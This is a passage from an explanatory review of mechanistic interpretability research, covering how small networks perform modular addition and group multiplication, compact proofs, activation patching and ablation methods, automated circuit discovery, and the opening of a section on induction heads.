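Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, which is 2. With k = 1, a step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 is at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. Those are the coordinates of 2, at 102.9°. The algorithm needs no separate step to subtract 7, because sines and cosines repeat after a full turn. The logits for all seven candidates are:

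| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Adding a second frequency increases the gap to 1.60, because the two frequencies arrange the wrong answers in different orders around the circle. Modulo 113, a single frequency would be nearly useless, since the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

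### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves, to each part of the network. The embedding had substantial components at only six of 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. One attention head's pattern repeated at frequency 35, and one neuron's activation repeated at frequency 42. Such regularity is unlikely to arise by chance, but it does not show how the network uses the waves.

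The weights gave more direct evidence. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. If the explanation is right, the neurons' activations along those directions should follow cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), and these functions explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. The sum of five cosines that the algorithm predicts explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

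For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Each of these neurons also affected the logits only through waves of its own frequency, so each frequency has its own group of neurons.

The last test was ablation, which means removing part of the computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five reduced it by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise. Keeping only the ten directions between neurons and logits halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

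Together these results make a strong case, and Nanda and colleagues described the network as fully reverse-engineered. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that their explanation left the MLP layer as a black box. They had shown that cos w(a + b) is present in the neurons' activations, but not how the neurons compute it when they can only add and set negative numbers to zero. The later paper describes the layer as performing numerical integration, which approximates an integral by adding many small terms.

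### Watching the algorithm form

The test accuracy of a network that will later grok does not improve for thousands of epochs. Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could check whether it was forming during that time. They defined two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves the algorithm uses at the five key frequencies. It is low only if the rotation algorithm works well by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed from the logits. Memorised answers should involve all frequencies about equally, so removing five should barely affect them. A high excluded loss therefore means the network relies on rotation even for pairs it could have memorised.

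The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network had built the rotation algorithm gradually, well before its test accuracy jumped. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay favours rotation because rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does.

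This explains one case of grokking well but did not predict it. Both measures use the key frequencies of the trained network, so researchers can calculate them only after training. Nanda and colleagues also said they had no general way to predict when such a jump would happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks reliably find this algorithm, which they named the Clock. They trained transformers to add modulo 59. In some, they replaced the attention pattern with a constant one, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. Both kinds of network learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but those with constant attention used a different algorithm.

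The Clock has to multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. Ordinary attention can do this, but constant attention can only add the inputs. The alternative, which Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza, first takes the midpoint of the two inputs' points on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on the same line through the centre. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 and 1 + 1 both equal 2. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is at 231.4°, and that of 1 and 1 is directly opposite, at 51.4°. Doubling either angle gives 102.9°, the position of 2. Neurons can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t.

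The two algorithms give different logits:

Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos (w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.90 for 5 and 4, but only 0.22 for 3 and 6, which also add up to 2 modulo 7. If two numbers are exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre and the algorithm can't determine their sum. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. Using several circles reduces this problem, because each circle puts different pairs opposite each other. One Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, and 91.4% accurate with three.

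They told the algorithms apart by checking whether the correct logit depended on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The dependence was strong in the constant-attention network and much weaker in the ordinary one. They also measured how each logit responded to small changes in the two input vectors. The Pizza uses only the sum of the vectors, so a change to either should have the same effect. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. With the circles isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits. The Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence for an explanation.

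Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually from constant to ordinary. The networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly sharply, and wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary before they switched. Some networks may have mixed the two. But by a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer networks and about a tenth of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these.

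In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a whole number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a small set, and only one number belongs to both sets.

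A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors, so the networks use a more approximate method. Each neuron uses one frequency and activates for a run of neighbouring answers on that frequency's circle. Neurons with other frequencies activate for other sets of answers, and the right answer is the one that best fits them all. McCracken and colleagues proved that a few random frequencies are enough in an idealised network. By their formula, four frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value. Six frequencies are enough for the same guarantee with a modulus ten times as large. In trained networks of several types, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as predicted.

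Whether this settles the matter depends on what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute their features in very different ways, just as two programs can search a graph in the same order with different data structures. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing which circuit it has. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes the two transformers only as "claimed to learn" Clocks and Pizzas.

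### Two explanations of the same networks

The Clock and the Pizza describe different networks, but in a related dispute, two teams trained the same kind of network on the same task, group multiplication, and explained it differently. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, and modular addition is a simple example. Both teams focused on S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

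*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalised the rotation algorithm. Each element g of a group can be represented by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The paper proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), then multiplies that by the inverse of ρ(c) for each candidate answer c. If c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal). In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is twice the quantity the rotation algorithm computes.

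Their evidence resembled that for modular addition. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that matched ρ(ab) for the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately had no effect. They also reproduced the restricted and excluded loss results. They concluded that every network across seven groups used this algorithm, but that different random starting weights led to different choices of representation. They called this weak universality, and concluded that strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, did not hold.

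Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no matrix multiplication, except for a trivial one-dimensional representation that records whether a rearrangement is odd or even. In their account, each neuron tests a simple fact, such as whether object 1 ends up in place 5. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to place 2. Object 1 then ends up in place 5 only if the second rearrangement moves whatever is in place 2 to place 5. The neuron assigns a number to each intermediate place, for instance 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the number for the place where the first rearrangement puts object 1 and subtracts the number for the place whose object the second rearrangement moves to place 5. If the two places are the same, the result is zero. A positive result activates the neuron, which rules out place 5 for object 1. A neuron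 with the signs reversed handles negative results. There are 25 such facts, and together they identify the answer.

The rearrangements that share such a fact form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. Stander and colleagues found that nearly all neurons in 228 networks took roughly constant values on the cosets of some subgroup. They tested their account by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to zero, whereas reversing both should preserve it, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which is positive for any nonzero result, the loss fell, which Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm does not predict. Most of the original evidence, however, was consistent with both accounts.

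Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that Chughtai's and Stander's teams had each correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. For S₅, one common representation consists of 120 matrices that each shuffle the same five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. The neurons are constant on cosets, as Stander's team found, because the matrices shuffle the vectors. They also show the pattern that Chughtai's team found, since they are built from one representation.

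This account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The less common one shuffles a set of at least ten vectors, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the more common one. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain. The results went in the same direction, so the original tests supported the coset account less strongly than they had seemed to.

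### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues needed a stricter way to compare explanations, and they took one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). This method turns an explanation into a guarantee that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. A program called a verifier calculates this lower bound from the weights and the explanation, and it must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound and requires no understanding, but it takes the most computation. A good explanation should give a bound nearly as high with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, whatever method produced it.

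Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The mechanism is easy to describe. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number, because each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4, and then it copies that number to the output. They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which relied on this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

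| Method | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into parts and check a reduced set of inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because of a mathematical property of these networks. If a network is right on certain simple inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated inputs that combine them.

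The last row shows a loss of accuracy because a proof is a stricter test than an ordinary ablation. In an ablation, researchers replace the unexplained parts of a network with something neutral, such as their average. A proof has to assume that those parts do as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors in several matrices can combine, in the worst case, into an error far larger than the real one. They called this structureless noise, and suspected that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

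Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and measures how far the correct logit exceeds the others. It then bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that difference, the real network must also give the correct answer. For 45 of the 100 networks, the verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing, and when the researchers inspected those networks, they found that many didn't fit the explanation, which they might not have noticed otherwise.

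A verifier based on the coset account gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that this does not refute the account. The account leaves many weights unspecified, so the verifier had to assume the worst case for all of them, and a better proof might give a higher bound. Although a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a low one may only mean that the proof is weak.

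### From small networks to large ones

These studies show that ordinary training can produce an algorithm people can understand, and that researchers can recover it from the weights in considerable detail. This doesn't establish that large models consist of such algorithms. Modular addition has an exact solution using a few sines and cosines, but no comparable mathematics exists for writing a letter or judging an argument.

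The researchers also had advantages that they would lose with a language model. Stander and colleagues list a small network, access to every possible input, and a deterministic task that mathematicians have long studied. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Even with these advantages, Stander and colleagues found the work difficult and the result surprising. Nanda and colleagues said that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task, and that larger models would need automated methods.

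Chughtai and colleagues similarly concluded from their results on universality that explaining one network is not enough to explain the next, since even networks with identical architectures and training data learn different representations. They still hoped for something like a periodic table of features, with each network using a different selection.

Compact proofs would be most valuable for large models, where checking every input is impossible, but worst-case errors accumulate over more layers in those models. Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst-case guarantee with an estimate of how unexplained errors typically combine. The resulting bound would lack the certainty of a proof but might be high enough to use.

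## Interventions that locate a computation

Researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour of a language model, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and look for the parts that produce it. They change an activation while the model runs and measure how the output changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs on two prompts, a clean one such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a corrupted one such as "The Colosseum is in".

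1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the value saved in step 1.

If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information that matters for the answer. The researcher repeats step 3 for every head or layer of interest.

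A common output measure is the difference between two logits, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers rescale it into a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. The scores of different parts need not add up to 1. For example, if one head passes its result to a later layer, patching either of them may give the same score of 0.75.

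Patching can only find parts of the network that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, while swapping in an Italian translation finds the parts that deal with the language and may miss those that recall the fact, since both prompts involve the same fact. They recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, before moving on to single heads or neurons.

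### Restoring and damaging

The procedure above restores a part in a corrupted run. A researcher can also go the other way and damage a part in a clean run by copying in its corrupted activation. Restoring tests whether the part is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and damaging tests whether the part is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these experiments are not mirror images, and show why with three components, of which only C connects to the output:

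| How C works | Restoring one part has an effect for | Damaging one part has an effect for |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B and C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B and C | C only |

Restoring A has no effect in the first row because B is still corrupted, and damaging A has no effect in the second because B still works. A researcher who runs only one kind of experiment can therefore miss two of the three components.

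Restoring a late component can also show that the computation passes through it without showing which earlier steps it depends on. Suppose a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behaviour, because its saved activation already reflects both clean words and a working head.

### Choosing the replacement

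Ablation usually means damaging a part of the network without using a matching corrupted prompt. Zero ablation replaces the part's activation with zero, which requires no other data. Mean ablation replaces it with the part's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the part's activation on another input. A single resampled activation may be unrepresentative, so researchers have to average over many runs.

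Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the input, not that the model would work without it. If a part outputs about 5 on every input, later layers may depend on that 5 even though it carries no information about the input. Zero ablation would break the model and make the part look informative. Mean ablation would keep the 5, but it removes variation, and the average can be a value that never occurs, as when a part that outputs either 10 or −10 averages zero. Resampling keeps the usual range of values and breaks only their connection to the current input.

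All three methods test particular replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation with a stricter check on a proposed circuit. This check covers the whole range of activations that a continuous set of inputs could produce outside the circuit, and the circuit passes only if none of these activations shifts the output by more than a chosen tolerance.

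### Paths and gradients

Patching a component affects everything that comes after it. If patching head A changes the output, A might act only through a later head B, or it might act directly while B amplifies or cancels A's signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because it changes only what A sends to one chosen component.

The extra detail costs many more runs. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, but about 32,000 connections, or edges, between components. Attribution patching avoids running the model once for each of them by using the gradient, the slope of the output measure m with respect to each activation a:

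estimated effect = (a_new − a_old) · ∂m/∂a

Two ordinary runs give the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives all the slopes. Edge attribution patching applies the same method to edges and keeps those with the highest scores.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays constant. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1) and the patch changes a from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. A variant called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two runs. In this example the average slope is 2/3, and 3 × 2/3 gives the correct answer. In a real network many activations change together, so the average is no longer exact. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports that EAP-IG's developers found that its scores correlate only weakly with the true effects of edges.

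### Pruning a circuit automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several research teams had found circuits in the same way. They chose a behaviour and a measure, divided the model into components, and then patched away one connection after another. Conmy and colleagues automated the last step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It needs a graph G of the model's components and edges, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ:

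1. Let the circuit H be the whole graph G, and order its components from output to input.
2. Take the next component v, and consider each edge w → v that enters it.
3. Remove the edge temporarily, by giving v the value that w produced on the corrupted prompt. Call the result H_new.
4. Calculate D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H). If the increase is less than τ, make the removal permanent. Otherwise put the edge back.
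5. When no components are left, return H.

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model's output less accurately.

One test of ACDC, an algorithm that finds circuits automatically, used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It also recovered all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had described.

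ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. It tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, and its results depended heavily on the measure and the corrupted prompts. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zero ablation, so resampling isn't always the better choice. The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests edges. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second still works, and then keeps the second. The circuit it finds therefore doesn't show that the first would also have worked.

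ACDC also starts its search from scratch for every new behaviour. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune GPT-2 small for many behaviours. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to 3,000 edges. At each step, the program cuts 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cuts all the edges leaving one component, or stops. Its reward increases as the circuit shrinks, but drops sharply if the circuit's faithfulness falls below a target. Faithfulness is 1 minus the ratio of the circuit's KL divergence from the full model to the divergence when every edge is cut.

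Khadka trained the program on 12 behaviours and tested it on seven others. For four of the behaviours, the methods needed these numbers of edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.9:

| Behaviour | ACDC (runs of the model) | EAP-IG | Learned program (runs of the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number greater than another | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Name that completes a sentence | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
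| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Capital of a country | Not reached (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650, reaching 0.89 (2,364) |

The EAP-IG column gives the better of two ways of scoring edges, and choosing edges from those scores takes almost no computation. ACDC usually found the smallest circuit. The learned program (the last two rows) appears to need little computation only because the table omits the roughly 600,000 runs used to train it and the further 40,000 or so used to adapt it to each new behaviour. Khadka claims no overall saving in computation. More interestingly, pruning skill transferred to behaviours the program had not seen. After adaptation, its circuits were smaller than those of programs trained from scratch for more than twice as long.

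None of these methods determines what the surviving components compute. *MechRL* and ACDC automate the search for a circuit, but people still have to interpret it.

### Testing a whole hypothesis

Redwood Research proposed causal scrubbing, a method for testing an interpretation that states a role for each part of a computation. It tests the whole interpretation at once by replacing every activation that the interpretation implies is replaceable.

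Take a network that receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two answers, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the correct answer is yes. The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. For D, it picks a random input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4).
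2. For A, it picks another input whose first number is above 3, as 8 is. For B, it picks one whose second number is not above 3, as 0 is not.
3. Within A, it keeps the chosen first number but takes the other two from a random input, since A should ignore them. It treats B in the same way.
4. For C, it uses any input at all.

The network then computes its output from this patchwork. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well on average, over many such samples, as it did before.

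Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. Two partial hypotheses preserved 88% and 84% of its performance, and a more specific one that combined them preserved 72%. In a two-layer language model, a simple account of induction heads preserved only 35%. A revised account, in which the heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and information could travel by additional routes, preserved 86%. The simple account described a real mechanism but left out much of how it works.

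A hypothesis can pass the test even if it is wrong or incomplete. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a part of the network detects. An incomplete account can also look complete if it leaves out a mechanism that suppresses the right answer. The percentages are also hard to interpret. One of the researchers wrote a few months later that they did not really know what the numbers meant, and suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. Another researcher applied a version of the test to the rotation account of modular addition and said it held up well.

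With interchange interventions, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, researchers predict how the output should change when they replace an activation with its value from another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first stores the sum of the first two at some location L. A researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at L with its value from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if the network didn't use L, it would still be 6. If every pair of inputs gives the predicted result, and a similar test succeeds for the location of the third number, the simple algorithm accurately summarizes the network's causal structure. In practice the match is partial, and researchers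 report the percentage of correct predictions, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to Google's language model BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined "every", "some", "no" and "not" in tricky ways. BERT was right 88% of the time, and its activations partly matched a tree-shaped logical procedure for the task. An older type of network was right only 46% of the time and showed no such structure.

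A researcher still has to guess where each variable is, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that wrong guesses can miss real structure. A later method, distributed alignment search, finds a suitable direction in activation space through training. Geiger (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, unifies this method, patching, path patching and causal scrubbing in one mathematical theory. A common theory makes their claims easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose the prompts and the measure.

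### Results that depend on the set-up

Those choices can change which parts look important. Meng and colleagues made the influential claim that GPT models recall facts in their early and middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject. They had corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject's token vectors. Zhang and Nanda used the same method on GPT-2 XL and also found a clear peak in the middle layers, but the peak was two to five times lower when they instead replaced the subject with a similar one.

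Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the fact. Their evidence comes from prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output, and on clean prompts they give it 58% of their attention. After noise was added to the second "John", they gave 26% to "Mary" and 21% to "John". Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide them then gave a recovery score of only 0.49, compared with 1.04 when the prompt was corrupted by changing the second "John" to "Mary" instead. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words where possible, but they don't call the results from noise illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak.

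The choice of words to swap also affects the results. Corrupting only the second "John" revealed just one of the three main name-copying heads, while changing both names in the first clause revealed all three with almost every technique. This is probably because the second change altered the names themselves rather than which one was repeated.

Probability can be a misleading measure of the output. It rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as a logit increases, so adding 2 to the logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the logit's starting value. Probability can also hide heads that work against the right answer. In one experiment, the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which has no such floor.

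But the logit difference can also improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the earlier example, the corrupted run favours "Rome" by 1.0. A patch that scrambles the model until it prefers neither city raises the difference from −1.0 to 0, which gives a recovery score of 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's logit separately and comparing several measures. Control patches also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) credits a circuit with an effect only if the real patch outperforms two controls: one copied from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and one applied to an equal number of random heads outside the circuit.

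In their patching experiments, Meng and colleagues restored groups of neighbouring MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda found that this typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The layers may work together, but the result then describes the group and not the layer at its centre.

### Self-repair

Other parts of a model sometimes compensate for an ablation. When researchers remove one of the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads that had contributed little begin to copy names in its place. McGrath and colleagues called such self-repair the Hydra effect and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Removing a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference might therefore reduce the difference by only 0.6.

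Ablation then underestimates the head's normal role, though an effect of 0.6 is still visible. To see what the head does in the intact model, researchers can measure what it adds directly to the logits in an ordinary run, before any backup has responded. Ablation instead measures how much the model depends on the head. Removing the main and backup heads together can reveal the redundancy, if the researcher already suspects which heads to remove.

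### Patching a single direction

A whole head or layer usually carries several features, so researchers also patch single directions. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the amounts of v in a component's activations on inputs A and B, the patch is:

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B)v

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input to its output. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output normally comes only from the third unit, because the first has no effect on it and the second is always zero.

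Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1, along a direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values on input 1 are (1, 0, 1). The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is what a successful patch should produce, but the third unit did not change. The patch activated the dormant second unit through variation in the disconnected first unit.

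In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode which position held the right name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed little. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching that direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues argued that directions like this probably exist in every MLP layer between two communicating components, and that it is implausible that all those layers use the information.

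*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejected the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested a direction by removing the part of it that cannot affect the output and checking whether the patch still worked. In the copying network, the obviously correct direction is the third unit alone. Patching that unit's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5, but after the removal the output is only 1.8, so the correct direction fails the test. Wu and colleagues argued that activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, and that this variation is a fact about the network's geometry.

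Their example shows that the test is unreliable, but the misleading direction fails it too. The same calculation gives that direction an output of 2.6, so it fails less badly than the correct one. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part to length 1, and both directions then pass with an output of 5, so neither form of the test can distinguish them in this network.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in MLP layers had produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% for directions in some of their own work, and they interpreted this as a failure to find anything. That is a fair objection to treating the direction as a convincing discovery that turned out to be false. But the basic point still holds, because a direction can shift the output considerably in a layer where patching the whole layer does not.

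Comparing the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole component is useful but not decisive. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they considered genuine, and they supported this view with further experiments on the mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. A successful patch cannot show that ordinary inputs use the pathway, so researchers need separate evidence of that.

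### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues then edited facts in the layers they had located. They used a rank-1 edit, which adds a matrix of the form ukᵀ to a layer's weights. This changes the layer's output for an input x by (k · x)u, so the edit strongly affects inputs that resemble k and has little effect on others. With a suitable k and u, a model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris will place it in another city. The success of such edits seemed to support the claim that the edited layer stored the fact.

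Hase and colleagues (2023) tested this connection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that it did not hold. As Makelov and colleagues describe the result, rank-1 edits can work even in layers where patching suggests the fact is not stored. Patching was therefore a poor way to choose which layer to edit.

Makelov and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. They showed that patching one direction in an MLP layer is roughly equivalent to a rank-1 edit of its weights. An edit can therefore create a signal along a dormant pathway and override the model's answer later in the network, even if that layer didn't store the original fact. They also cite findings that editing one fact often fails to change others that logically follow from it, as expected if an edit overrides an answer without changing the underlying knowledge.

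Patching may still have correctly located the layers whose activations carry the fact during an ordinary run, because changing the weights in many different places may force a different answer. But a successful edit is then weak evidence about where a model stores a fact, and someone who wants to change a fact has to test possible edits directly.

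## Circuits found in language models

Patching shows which parts of a model a behaviour depends on. A circuit study also tries to identify what each part does and to check that the parts together produce the behaviour. The best-known studies of language models date from 2022 and 2023 and examined models that are small or old by today's standards. Other researchers have since retested the findings on new prompts and other models, so it is now clearer which claims hold up.

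### The induction mechanism

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B. Elhage and colleagues had found in two-layer transformers that a pair of attention heads in different layers can predict the next token, C, in two steps:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of C now holds the information that B came just before.
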